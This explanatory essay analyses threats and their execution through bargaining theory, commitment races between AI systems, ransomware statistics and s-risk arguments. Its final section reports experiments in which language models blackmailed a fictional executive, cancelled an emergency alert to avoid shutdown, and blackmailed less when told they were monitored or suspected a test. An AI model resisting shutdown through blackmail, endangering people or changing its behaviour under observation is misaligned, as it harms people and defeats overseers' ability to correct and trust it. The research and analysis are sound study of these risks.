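Under the coco value, described earlier as a guide for a fair arbiter, Alice would gain from having her button. Pressing it would leave her $9,500 ahead of Bob, so she gets half of their combined $20,000 plus half of that lead, or $14,750. Bob gets $5,250. If Bob could go into debt and the button did ten times as much damage, Alice's share would rise to $59,750.

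Diffractor proposes an alternative called the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", in which nobody tries to lower anyone else's payoff. For two players who can pay each other, it works as follows:

1. A coin toss decides who moves first.
2. The first mover chooses an action and gets the largest total that the two could then share, minus the most that the other could get by acting selfishly.
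3. The second mover gets the rest of the largest total that the two could reach with any actions.
4. Each player's ROSE value is the average over both results of the coin toss.

If Alice moves first and leaves the button alone, the total is $20,000 and Bob could get $10,000 by himself, so she gets the remaining $10,000. If she presses it, the total is $9,500 and Bob could get nothing by himself, so she gets $9,500. She does better by leaving it alone. If Bob moves first, they again get $10,000 each, so the button is worth nothing to her. Making it more destructive doesn't help her, because the extra damage lowers the total by as much as it lowers what Bob could get by himself.

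The ROSE value is less resistant to conditional threats. Suppose Alice has a device that presses the button only if Bob fails to pay her $1,000. If she moves first and turns it on, the total is still $20,000 because Bob can pay, but he can keep at most $9,000, so she gets $11,000. If Bob moves first, she gets $10,000, so her average is $10,500. She gains half of what she demands, and would gain more by demanding more. But the harm only has to be bad enough that Bob would rather pay, so under this rule Alice would have no reason to search for whatever he disvalues most.

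Diffractor proves that in a simple case, where one player can act and the other can only pay, the ROSE value is the only solution with certain attractive properties. He has no equally satisfying proof for the general case, and no argument that agents would arrive at the ROSE value on their own. Alice would prefer the coco value, so she would need a reason to accept anything else.

One reader of the proposal described a baker who has already made a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. The ROSE value gives the baker almost nothing, because throwing the loaf away wouldn't benefit him, so refusing to sell it gives him no more bargaining power than Alice's button gives her. He can avoid this by agreeing on a price before he starts baking.

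## Why threats are sometimes carried out

When Alice presses her button, she and Bob both end up worse off than if he had paid her or she had let the matter drop. Since a better outcome for both always exists, something must have kept them from reaching it.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, studied the same puzzle for states. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, and both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, let *p* be side A's chance of winning, and let *c*A and *c*B be the two sides' costs of war as fractions of what is at stake. Both sides then prefer peace if A's share is between

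*p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B

The range of deals that both sides would prefer to a conflict is as wide as their combined losses from fighting, so the more destructive the conflict would be, the wider the range.

Sides that can't divide what they are fighting over can still settle by lottery. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Clifton gives the example of two countries that want the same territory and trust the same war simulator. If one country wins 70% of the simulated wars, they can hold a lottery that gives it a 70% chance of getting the territory, and both avoid the damage of a real war.

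Two fully informed, rational agents should therefore never end up carrying out threats against each other. Alice would know whether Bob was going to give in and would threaten him only if he was. Fearon argues that rational states end up at war mainly for two reasons: they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they can't trust each other to keep a deal.

Lack of trust can ruin a ransom payment too. Alice still has her button after Bob pays, and if he expects her to keep coming back until he has nothing left, he might as well refuse at once. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025), in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, describe a company without backups that paid attackers €10,000 in 2021. The attackers then claimed that this was the price per server and demanded about €1.3 million. The company refused and spent €2.5–3.5 million on recovery. (The researchers altered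 the figures somewhat to protect the company's identity.)

### Hidden costs and bluffs

Bob might have secretly moved $8,000 of his savings out of the button's reach, so that he would lose only $2,000 if Alice pressed it. Alice thinks there is a 20% chance that he has done this, and she has bound herself to press the button if he refuses. If she demands just under $2,000, he will pay in either case. If she demands just under $10,000, he will pay only if he hasn't moved the money, and her average gain will be just under

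0.8 × 10,000 − 0.2 × 500 = $7,900

She does better with the larger demand, even though it gives her a one-in-five chance of having to press the button. It stays better unless she thinks Bob is more than 76% likely to have moved his money. If pressing the button cost her $5,000, the threshold would be 53%. Threateners who lose less by carrying out a threat therefore have more reason to make demands that some victims will refuse. Fearon proves a similar result for states: if an aggressor is unsure how much a war would harm its opponent, and the war would do little enough harm to the aggressor itself, its best demand carries some risk of war.

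Bob would like to tell Alice that his money is safe, but he would say so even if it weren't, so she learns nothing. He could show her the hidden account, but then she might find a way to reach it. Japan had a similar problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty, partly because Japan knew much more about both armies. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing Japan's war plan would have made it less useful. Russia expected Japan to back down and made no real concessions, and Japan chose war.

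Honest warnings can fail for the same reason. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave such statements little weight because Russia had reason to make them whether or not it would fight. Three days earlier, one German official had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

To be believed, a state has to do something a bluffer would avoid. Mobilizing troops can work because it creates a real risk of war, which a state that doesn't want to fight has more reason to fear. So a rational state may deliberately risk a war to show that it is serious.

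A threatener can also carry out part of its threat, but when harm is cheap, this is weak evidence that it will carry out the rest. If Alice's costs are proportional to the damage, destroying $500 of Bob's savings costs her $25. She would gladly spend that to obtain $1,000 even if she were bluffing about the rest, so the demonstration proves only that she is able to destroy his savings. A demonstration would deter a bluffer only if it cost more than the $1,000 she hopes to gain, and even ruining Bob completely would cost Alice only $500.

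Partial execution also does harm whether or not the victim gives in. A threatener that cuts power to one ward to show it could cut power to the whole hospital has already endangered patients, and the patient-care system can't undo this by giving in.

### Commitments made too early

Two agents can also commit themselves to positions that turn out to be incompatible. The standard model is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other now has to swerve or crash. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, neither can avoid a crash.

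Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that AI systems may have reason to commit themselves as early as possible. He calls agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating and usually give in to credible threats themselves. The agent that commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.

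In his example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than Nash's bargaining solution gives. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a rival rule that sometimes gives a different split. When they meet many years later, each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they are locked into all-out war.

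In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each build a successor bound to demand 60% of some resource. If it takes even a short time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out, and together they will demand 120% of the resource.

Kokotajlo argues that even a very capable system might not see the danger and wait, because the incentive is to commit before thinking for long. It may therefore make its most important commitments while it is still fairly ignorant. All the agents would benefit if everyone learned more first, but each benefits from committing sooner. People rarely get into such fights, but Kokotajlo argues that an AI system can make a lasting commitment by altering its code and may be harder to retaliate against. These are good reasons not to take much comfort from human behavior, but they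 don't show that AI systems will race to commit, and Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

There is also no agreed solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligent system could avoid its opponent's influence by not simulating the opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

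### A worked game of Chicken

Clifton gives Chicken the following payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

| | Second player yields | Second player stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **First player yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **First player stands firm** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In a dispute over a threat, the victim stands firm by refusing the demand, and the threatener stands firm by carrying out the threat if the victim refuses. The game has two equilibria in which one player always yields and the other always stands firm. The threat is not carried out in either, but the players may disagree about which one they are in. If each expects the other to yield, the victim refuses and the threatener carries out the threat.

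In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random. Let *s* be the probability that the other player stands firm. Yielding gives an average of −*s*, because a player who yields loses 1 whenever the other stands firm. Standing firm gives an average of (1 − *s*) − 10*s*, or 1 − 11*s*. A player is willing to choose at random only if these averages are equal, which requires *s* = 0.1. Each player therefore stands firm 10% of the time, and they collide 1% of the time. Each player loses 10 in a collision, so the expected loss from collisions is 0.1 each.

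If each player loses *C* in a collision instead of 10, the same calculation gives *s* = 1/*C*. The chance of a collision is 1/*C*², and each player's expected loss from collisions is 1/*C*. In this model, raising *C* from 10 to 100 lowers the chance that each player stands firm from 10% to 1%, the chance of a collision from 1% to 0.01%, and the expected loss from 0.1 to 0.01.

The result changes if collisions can also happen by accident. An automatic system might mistake a late payment for a refusal, for example, or a fault might set off the harm before the deadline. Let the chance of an accident be 0.1%, whatever the players do. This doesn't change how often either player stands firm, because the accident is equally likely in both cases. But it adds 0.001 × *C* to each player's expected loss:

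| Cost of a collision to each player | Chance of a deliberate collision | Expected loss from deliberate collisions | Expected loss from accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001 | 1 | 1.001 |

Raising the cost from 10 to 100 leaves the total unchanged, because the players' extra caution offsets the accidents. Raising it to 1,000 makes the total about nine times as large, nearly all of it from accidents. The table ignores the tiny chance that both kinds of collision would have happened at once.

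Hostages may lose far more than either AI system takes into account. If a collision cuts a hospital's power, each system might lose 10 while the patients lose 5,000. If both systems ignore the patients' losses, they will still collide deliberately 1% of the time, and the patients will lose 50 on average, 500 times as much as either system. If both systems counted the patients' losses in full, deliberate collisions would almost disappear, but the patients would still lose an average of 5 to accidents.

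The 0.1% accident rate is only an illustration, and nobody knows the rate for threats between AI systems. Human extortionists make mistakes. Meurs and colleagues found that 8 of 119 ransomware victims who paid received a decryption key that at first worked only partly or not at all. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists rigid and mistaken commitments as a risk, and suggests research on keeping humans involved in decisions and on limiting how far AI systems can commit themselves. Either measure might let someone stop a threat that was about to go wrong, though a threatener would resist having its commitments weakened.

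### Onlookers

Alice might press her button to frighten her other victims, even if she knew that Bob would never give in. Bob might refuse in order to discourage other threateners. A deal that would be best for the two of them can then fail because each cares more about reputation than about this dispute.

Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers accept this kind of risk. In *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, Horner (2016) reports that the economist Todd Sandler and colleagues found that countries that negotiated with terrorists faced up to 87% more kidnappings than those that did not pay. Sandler estimated that each hostage freed by a concession led to about one more kidnapping.

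Hostages already in captivity seem to do worse when their government refuses to make concessions. *American Hostages More Likely to Die than Others from the West* (Bergen, 2017) describes research by the think tank New America on 1,185 Westerners from 32 countries who had been taken hostage by terrorist, militant and pirate groups since 2001. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* reports that, among hostages held by jihadist groups, 81% of those from the European Union went free, compared with 33% from Britain and 25% from the United States. Britain and the United States have policies against making concessions, while several European countries are known to pay ransoms.

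Ransom policy may not explain the whole gap. Christopher Mellon, the report's lead author, pointed out that the European countries that pay lack the military capacity to attempt rescues, according to PBS. Captors may also have particular reasons to kill Americans. New America disputes the benefit of refusing to pay, since it found no sign that kidnappers disproportionately took citizens of countries that make concessions. There is therefore suggestive evidence that refusing endangers current hostages, and mixed evidence that it protects future ones.

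### Several threateners

A victim facing more than one threatener may be unable to satisfy them all. One AI system might threaten to cut the hospital's power unless the patient-care system hands over a computing cluster, while another threatens to do the same if the patient-care system complies. If each would carry out its threat 10% of the time, the patients face a 10% risk of losing power whichever demand the system meets.

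Limited resources have a similar effect. If ten threateners each demand 20 and the system has only 100 to spend, it can pay five of them. The chance that at least one of the other five cuts the power is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Paying nobody would raise this to 65%. The system assigns a power cut a disvalue of 500, so paying five is worth slightly more than it costs, but the patients are still in great danger.

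Fully informed threateners would foresee this, and some would give up or combine their demands. In practice, they might not know about one another, or each might hope the victim would meet its demands first. *Research priorities for preventing threats* lists the behavior of large populations of threateners and victims as an open question.

### What happened when ransomware victims refused

Ransomware gangs provide better data on carried-out threats than kidnappers do, because many of them announce their victims publicly. A gang steals an organization's files, lists the organization on a website with a countdown, and threatens to publish the files unless it pays. Müller and Yannikos (2026) collected 27,629 posts by 325 groups up to March 2026 for *Analyzing Concentration, Temporal Routines and Targeting in Public Ransomware Leak Site Data*. The posts show how common such threats are, but a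 listing doesn't prove that the gang published the files.

Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle*, followed what happened after victims were listed. They checked the website of LockBit, one of the most active gangs, every six hours for 532 days from June 2023. Of the 1,856 victims they saw, 981 first appeared with a countdown still running:

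| What happened next | Victims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit published data | 853 | 86.9% |
| The listing disappeared before publication, under normal conditions | 83 | 8.5% |
| The listing disappeared just after a police operation against LockBit | 45 | 4.6% |

LockBit published data from 91% of these victims, excluding the 45 cases that the police probably interrupted. Most of them had presumably refused to pay, so refusing did not stop LockBit from carrying out the threat. But the researchers had to infer this from the website. A listing might have disappeared because the victim paid or because the gang decided that the data was worthless. Victims who paid before LockBit listed them do not appear, so the figures can't show what share of all victims refused.

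LockBit sometimes published only a sample of the stolen data and offered to delete or sell the rest, at prices from $14,000 to nearly $40 million. Threateners can carry out part of a threat in this way to keep up the pressure, but it can work only while they still have something to hold back.

Meurs and colleagues combined Dutch police reports with cases from a company that helps victims respond to attacks. Their data covered 481 successful attacks on organizations between 2019 and 2022, and 119 of the victims (24.7%) paid. Victims with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to pay, as expected if they had less to lose. Attackers can't easily tell who has good backups, so this is a real example of how threateners come to demand too much when they don't know how much a victim stands to lose.

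The researchers also studied 237 negotiation transcripts. LockBit offered an average discount of 7.7%, and 6.7% of its victims paid. Three other large gangs offered average discounts of roughly 20–40%, and about a third of their victims paid. This fits the idea that gangs carry out more threats when their demands are inflexible. But gangs often publish transcripts after negotiations fail, so the collection may leave out many successful negotiations, perhaps more for some gangs than for others.

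LockBit needed a reputation for keeping its promises as well as for carrying out its threats. The police operation in February 2024 revealed that the gang had failed to delete data from victims who had paid. Max Smeets, a researcher interviewed in Computer Weekly's *Streisand effect*, said that an attempted revival of the gang received only eight payments between December 2024 and April 2025. The damage to its reputation was probably not the only reason for so few payments, because the police had also seized its servers.

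These findings apply best to AI systems in a position like LockBit's. Once a gang has stolen the files, publishing them takes almost no money or effort, its victims can rarely retaliate, and future victims are watching. An AI system that could threaten thousands of targets with harms that are easy to inflict might, for the same reasons, carry out most of the threats its targets refuse to give in to. The findings are much weaker evidence about a single dispute between two powerful AI systems that could badly damage each other and perhaps inspect each other's plans. Publishing files is also mild compared with the harms that writers on s-risks worry about most.

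### Whether better prediction would make execution rare

A footnote to *Research priorities for preventing threats* gives the case for optimism. A threatener that can predict its victim perfectly either foresees that the victim will give in, and never has to carry out the threat, or foresees a refusal and makes no threat. AI systems that predict each other well should therefore carry out threats much less often than people do. Better prediction would help most when one side has private information. For instance, Alice would not demand nearly $10,000 from Bob if she could tell that he had moved his savings.

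A comment on the same article points out that a threatener could commit to threatening everyone without reading their code, and a victim could commit to refusing without checking whether the threatener is serious. If both do this, the threatener carries out the threat even though each could have predicted the other. The same happens in a commitment race, where an agent gains by committing before it learns what its opponent will do. Prediction also gives a threatener no reason to spare a victim whose punishment will impress others, and it does not prevent accidents.

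Even if threateners came to carry out their threats only rarely, the threats they did carry out could still account for most of the expected harm. If they carried out one threat in ten and each of those caused 100 units of harm, the expected harm would be 10 units per threat. If they carried out only one in a thousand but each of those caused 100,000 units, it would be 100 units per threat.

Whether worse threats raise or lower the expected harm depends on how fast the chance of execution falls as threats get worse. In the game of Chicken, the probability of a deliberate collision falls faster than the harm from a collision grows, so larger stakes reduce the expected loss. This holds only if both players suffer the extra harm or at least care about it. If the extra harm falls on hostages neither player cares about, the players have no reason to be more careful, and a threat a thousand times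 worse produces a thousand times the expected harm. The same is true of accidents whose probability doesn't depend on the size of the threat.

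## How a carried-out threat compares with cruelty for its own sake

Someone who saw only the results of a carried-out threat might conclude that the threatener hated the people it hurt. The harm would closely match what the victim feared and might go on for a long time, and the threatener might keep the hostages alive to suffer.

A threatener can choose torment over death without hatred. Suppose a victim assigns a disvalue of 1,000 to a hostage's death and 50 to each day of torment. Torment is the stronger threat if it would last more than 20 days. The threatener also has a reason to keep the hostage alive, because it can offer to stop the torment if the victim gives in later, but it can't undo a death. If the victim assigned only 5 to each day of torment, death would be the stronger threat if the torment would last less than 200 days.

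Victims that care most about preventing suffering are the most exposed to threats of it. DiGiovanni describes moral views on which preventing intense suffering always takes priority over other goods. An agent with such a view would give up any amount of those other goods to make intense suffering even slightly less likely. It would have a reason to refuse a threat only if it expected giving in to lead to more suffering, for instance by attracting further threats.

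### Fiction's model of machine hatred

In Harlan Ellison's short story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967), three superpowers build giant computers to run a world war. The American one becomes sentient, absorbs the other two and calls itself AM. It kills almost everyone and keeps five survivors alive for 109 years to torture them. It has given Benny, once a brilliant and handsome scientist, the body of an ape, and made the idealist Gorrister apathetic. The five walk a hundred miles to find canned food, then have no tool to open it. After Ted, the narrator, helps the other four to die, AM turns him into a soft, slow blob and distorts his sense of time to worsen his misery.

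Ellison explained AM's hatred as frustration. AM has intelligence and enormous power but can't go anywhere, so it takes revenge on the species that made it. A threatener can act without such feelings, but it needs someone who cares about its hostages and has something to give. AM has already killed or absorbed everyone who might have bargained for the five, so a purely strategic machine in its place would have no reason to torture them.

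### Five tests

Five questions help to separate a strategic threatener from a sadist:

| Test | Strategic threatener | AM |
|---|---|---|
| Does it harm when it can gain nothing? | No | Yes |
| Does it stop when paid? | Usually | It asks for nothing |
| Does its target change with the victim's values? | Yes | It fits each torment to the sufferer |
| Would it prefer a cheaper, harmless threat that worked as well? | Yes | No |
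| Does it continue after the dispute is over? | Only if it has bound itself | Yes, for centuries |

The first test has a parallel in psychology. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others’ Pain* describes experiments by Erin Buckels and colleagues in which participants could blast an innocent opponent with loud noise. Only sadists were willing to spend extra time and energy to get the chance. With a threatener, hidden gains must also be ruled out, because ruining someone who will never give in can frighten other victims into doing so. The clearest sign of sadism would be secret harm to someone whom nobody would make concessions to protect.

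Whether payment prevents the harm is a less reliable way to tell a threat from cruelty. In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) study a threatener that can't commit to carrying out a threat or to holding back after payment. If the threatener would benefit from carrying out the threat, whether it can extract money depends on whether it can repeat the threat after being paid.

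Suppose that Alice would enjoy Bob's ruin as much as receiving $700. Pressing the button costs her $500, so she gains $200 overall whether or not he has just paid her, and a single payment doesn't protect him. But if he pays her $1,000 every month, she has reason not to press it, because ruining him would end the payments. A sadist who receives regular payments from its victim can look just like an extortionist who only wants money, at least until the payments are about to end.

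The third test works only if the one who decides and the one who suffers are different. AM tailors its torments to its captives, as a sadist who knows them well would. But if the record-keeping system took over negotiations from the patient-care system, a strategic threatener would switch from threatening the hospital to threatening the archive, while a sadist who wanted patients to suffer would still prefer to cut the hospital's power.

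The third test can distinguish a strategic threatener from a sadist but not from a spiteful agent. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. An agent that felt spite toward whoever was negotiating with it would also switch from the hospital to the archive.

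The fourth test does better. Baumann imagines a victim that strongly disvalues the existence of a platinum sphere of one exact size. Suppose the victim would give up 50 units of resources to prevent either the sphere or a power cut at the hospital. Making the sphere would take the threatener 1 unit, and causing the power cut would take 5. A strategic threatener would choose the sphere, while a sadist might gladly use the extra 4 units. If both took the same resources, a strategic threatener would have no preference, so passing this test doesn't show that it wants to spare anyone. It might also threaten both at once to put more pressure on the victim, and that wouldn't make it a sadist.

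### Why a commitment can look like hatred

A strategic threatener may go on causing harm long after it could gain anything. Suppose it has threatened 100 days of torment, which would cost it 1 per day. Once the victim has refused for good, the threatener would save money by stopping, and a victim that expects it to stop after one day faces a harm of only 50. To make the victim fear all 100 days, the threatener has to commit to them in advance, for instance by giving the hostages to a program that it can't call off. That program would still be running on day 60, even if the victim no longer existed and the threatener regretted the threat.

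Interpreting the fifth test therefore requires asking how the agent regards its own commitment. A strategic threatener would cancel the commitment if it could do so secretly and without losing anything, since the harm has no further use. It also would not have made the commitment unless it expected someone to learn of it. AM, by contrast, could stop at any moment and chooses to go on.

Some agents' behavior might fall between a carried-out threat and cruelty for its own sake. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton describes "unforgiving" agents, which would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept any settlement except their own favorite. Two such agents with different favorites would act as if they had made incompatible commitments, though neither chose to. Clifton considers such extreme preferences unlikely, but milder versions could also make conflict more likely.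 The hostages would suffer the same harm from an unforgiving agent as from one that had committed to its threat.

### How strategy can turn into malice

Alice's threat is weak because she would rather not press the button once Bob has refused. A desire for revenge would solve this. If she valued each dollar Bob lost at six cents, ruining him would be worth $600 to her, and she would willingly spend $500 on it. Anything above five cents would be enough. That threshold is 1 divided by her threat ratio of 20, so a threatener needs less spite when the harm costs less to inflict. With a threat ratio of 1,000, the threshold would be a tenth of a cent.

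Spite helps Alice extort Bob only if he expects her to spare him once he pays. If she always valued his losses at six cents per dollar, she would ruin him even after he paid, because destroying his remaining $9,000 would be worth $540 to her. Knowing this, Bob would not pay. Such general spite helps her only if she values his losses at between 5 and about 5.6 cents per dollar. If she is vengeful, and enjoys his losses only when he has refused her, she can value them at any amount above five cents and still give him a reason to pay. Macé and colleagues observe that a general wish to harm others is rare in humans, while a desire to punish perceived wrongdoers is widespread.

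The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank developed the idea that emotions can make threats believable. Hirshleifer wrote about it in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, and Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* that natural selection shaped feelings such as rage, jealousy and love to commit people to actions they might otherwise avoid. *Credible Threats* (2025) set out a theory in which threats work through beliefs and emotions, even where standard analyses predict that they will have no effect.

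Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, review their experiment testing part of this idea. People played the ultimatum game online for one dollar. Before making an offer, each proposer received a written demand and a short video of the responder, played by an actress with an angry or neutral face. When she demanded 70% of the money, proposers offered more on average if she looked angry. When she demanded 50%, which they already had reason to believe, her expression made no difference. The experiment is evidence that anger makes doubtful threats more believable. The stakes were tiny, though, and because the responder was acting, the experiment can't show whether angry people really carry out their threats.

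The same pressure could affect AI systems during training. Macé and colleagues suggest that training might favor a spiteful system because other agents, believing that it will accept heavy losses in a conflict, give in to it more often. This works only if the others can detect the spite. They also describe three ways in which spite could arise without helping a system make threats:

- **Competition.** Suppose that two systems would each score 10, but one can give up a point to cost the other three. It then wins by 9 to 7. If developers keep whichever system scores higher, they reward it for doing harm.
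- **Imitation.** A system that learns from people who retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them may learn to value retaliation.
- **Poor generalization.** A system may learn a tendency to punish that was useful in training and apply it where it serves no purpose.

Human revenge may be an example of poor generalization. Macé and colleagues cite a review that found that people don't consciously weigh deterrence when they take revenge, and may take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence. They also point out that training could fail to correct excessive punishment. If every system in training cooperates because it expects permanent punishment for cheating, no system ever has to punish another, so training gives them no reason to make their punishments milder.

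Once a system has become spiteful, it has less to lose from conflict, because the other side's losses partly make up for its own. In Fearon's example of two states dividing $100, each would accept any share above $30 rather than fight. If both states also valued each dollar the other lost at 50 cents, each would insist on at least $43.33, and the range of acceptable deals would shrink from $40 to about $13. If they valued the other's losses as much as their own gains, only an even split would avoid war, and it would leave them no better off than fighting.

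Developers could reduce these pressures by judging systems on their own scores instead of their rank, training them on fewer zero-sum games, and removing spiteful examples from human data. Macé and colleagues see two difficulties. AI systems may sometimes need to punish uncooperative behavior, and nobody has a good test for telling such punishment from spite. A system that looks less spiteful may also get worse deals from others. The researchers expect this effect to be small and the work to do somewhat more good than harm. They aren't confident that the work would succeed in a system whose goals had already gone wrong, because its final goals might have little to do with the tendencies it picked up in training.

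Malice could also result from a mistake. DiGiovanni describes how OpenAI tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible. A similar mistake in a system meant to reduce suffering might make it try to increase suffering.

### Whether carried-out threats could be an s-risk

Baumann considers threats an important form of agential s-risk, the kind in which somebody inflicts suffering on purpose. The argument has five premises:

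1. Several AI systems with conflicting goals will control vast resources.
2. At least one of them will strongly disvalue suffering and have something that another wants.
3. Causing suffering will be cheap for the threatener compared with what it might gain.
4. Some threats will involve suffering on an astronomical scale.
5. Threateners will carry out some of those threats.

If all five premises are true, astronomical suffering could occur even though no AI system wanted it. AI systems that care about people would satisfy part of the second premise, but they might not care about the kinds of minds that a threatener could create in large numbers.

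The first premise requires at least two powerful agents to survive, because a system with no rivals has nobody to threaten. DiGiovanni expects that AI systems could apply superhuman abilities to large-scale goals and would try to keep those goals from changing. One system might then defeat its competitors and control the future for a very long time. If at least two do survive, each may also be able to retaliate against the others. Whether the future will contain one dominant AI system or many is conjecture.

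One objection to the third premise is that astronomical suffering would take astronomical resources, which the threatener could use for its own goals. This limits the share of its resources that a threatener would risk, but not the absolute amount. Suppose that a successful threat would increase its resources by 1%, and that one in five threats fails and has to be carried out. The threat is worth making if the punishment would use less than 4% of its resources. For an AI system that controlled a galaxy, 4% would be an enormous amount.

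A sadist with the same galaxy might use all of it to cause suffering, at least 25 times as much as would be used to carry out a threat. Carried-out threats would then cause more suffering in expectation only if they were more than 25 times as likely as control by a sadist. That is possible, because few agents want suffering for its own sake, while agents with almost any goal could use more resources and might make threats to get them. But there is no evidence for estimating either probability, and it is uncertain whether the computations involved would produce any suffering.

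The fourth premise has no precedent. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself. It adds that this is hard to know, since it thinks fewer than 50 people work explicitly on reducing s-risks. The best historical comparison suggests that indifference may be the greater danger. DiGiovanni names factory farming as a plausible cause of a large fraction of all the suffering that has occurred on Earth. By 2020, people were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat, and none of that suffering was inflicted to threaten anyone. DiGiovanni responds to doubts about probability by arguing that the worst futures could contain far more suffering than typical ones, so even a small chance of them may matter a great deal. This is a reason to study the risk, but it makes the conclusion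 depend heavily on probabilities that nobody knows.

The fifth premise partly conflicts with the fourth. Clifton argues that AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts before they learn to inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. They might also delay making themselves easier to inspect for fear of falling behind. Both problems seem worst early on, when no AI system would yet control astronomical resources. Carried-out threats would become an s-risk only if early commitments lasted until much later or some causes of conflict persisted among very advanced systems. As a possible example of a persistent cause, Clifton suggests that a vast AI civilization's willingness to fight might be so complicated that others could discover it only through resource-intensive simulations.

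## How present AI systems threaten and respond to threats

Experiments could show whether an AI system chooses its threats by what its victim most disvalues. The threatener would need several harms to choose from, and the experimenters would have to change what the victim cares about and see whether the threatener's choice changes too. Researchers have put language models in many situations where the models could threaten someone, but usually with only one or two harmful ways to apply pressure. Such experiments can show that a model is willing to threaten an available harm, but not that it would choose the harm its victim most disvalues.

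### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests led by Aengus Lynch of 16 models from several developers. The legal scholar Peter Salib describes the tests in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025). Each model worked as an email agent at a fictional company, in most versions with a harmless goal such as promoting American industry. One email it could read showed that an executive called Kyle planned to shut it down and replace it, and another showed that he was having an affair. In some versions, more emails showed that colleagues had tried and failed to change Kyle's mind.

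Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail Kyle in 96% of runs. Among five leading models from five companies, the lowest rate was 79%. None of the models blackmailed anyone in control runs, where they faced no threat of replacement. This fits a strategic threatener better than a malicious one, as does the models' written reasoning. GPT-4.5 concluded that its best move was to "leverage Kyle's sensitive personal situation", although such reasoning may not reflect what produced the behavior.

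The threat had the same weakness as Alice's. Exposing the affair after the shutdown would not bring the agent back, and a deleted agent couldn't send emails unless it had arranged them beforehand. But the tests measured whether a model attempted blackmail, not whether Kyle had reason to believe the threat.

In another scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. The models canceled it about 60% of the time on average. Canceling the alert wasn't a threat, because Kyle's death would prevent the shutdown by itself, regardless of what he valued.

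Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic stressed it had deliberately limited the models' choices. Salib expects that many models would have tried persuasion first if the emails hadn't shown it failing. The blackmail runs therefore show that the models were willing to use leverage the experimenters supplied. The models did have to recognize that Kyle would want to keep the affair secret, which takes some understanding of what people disvalue. But they didn't have to choose between exposing the affair and some other harm that he might have minded more or less.

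### How later models behave

*From 8B to Frontier* reran the blackmail scenario on 22 models from nine developers, including several released in 2026, with 100 runs per condition. In one condition, the instructions also told the model not to jeopardize human safety:

| Model | Blackmail rate | Rate with the safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
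| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed in 95% of runs, even though it was newer than some of the models that never did. The differences between developers suggest that more capable models don't automatically blackmail less.

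Anthropic attributes much of its models' improvement to training. In one case it trained a model on a small set of conversations in which the model advised people about ethical dilemmas. The rate of harmful behavior in its tests fell to zero, even though the conversations contained no examples of a model acting on its own with tools. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude models have not blackmailed anyone in the company's tests since Claude Haiku 4.5.

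The newer models may also have realized they were being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the scenario as a test in all its runs, and a reader of *From 8B to Frontier* suggested that this might explain its low rate. In the 2025 experiments, models blackmailed less when they suspected the situation was fake. The zeros are therefore good evidence about how the models behave in this scenario, but weaker evidence about whether they would make threats in a setting they believed was real.

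Some models also blackmailed less often when they might be caught. GPT-4.1 blackmailed Kyle in 71% of runs when it was told that a compliance team would review its actions, 24 percentage points less than when it was told that nobody would. The models that blackmailed less may have been avoiding detection, or they may have taken the mention of a compliance team as a hint to behave well. DeepSeek V3.2 hardly changed, at 94% and 98%. If AI threateners differ this much in how they respond to oversight, a penalty for extortion would deter only some of them.

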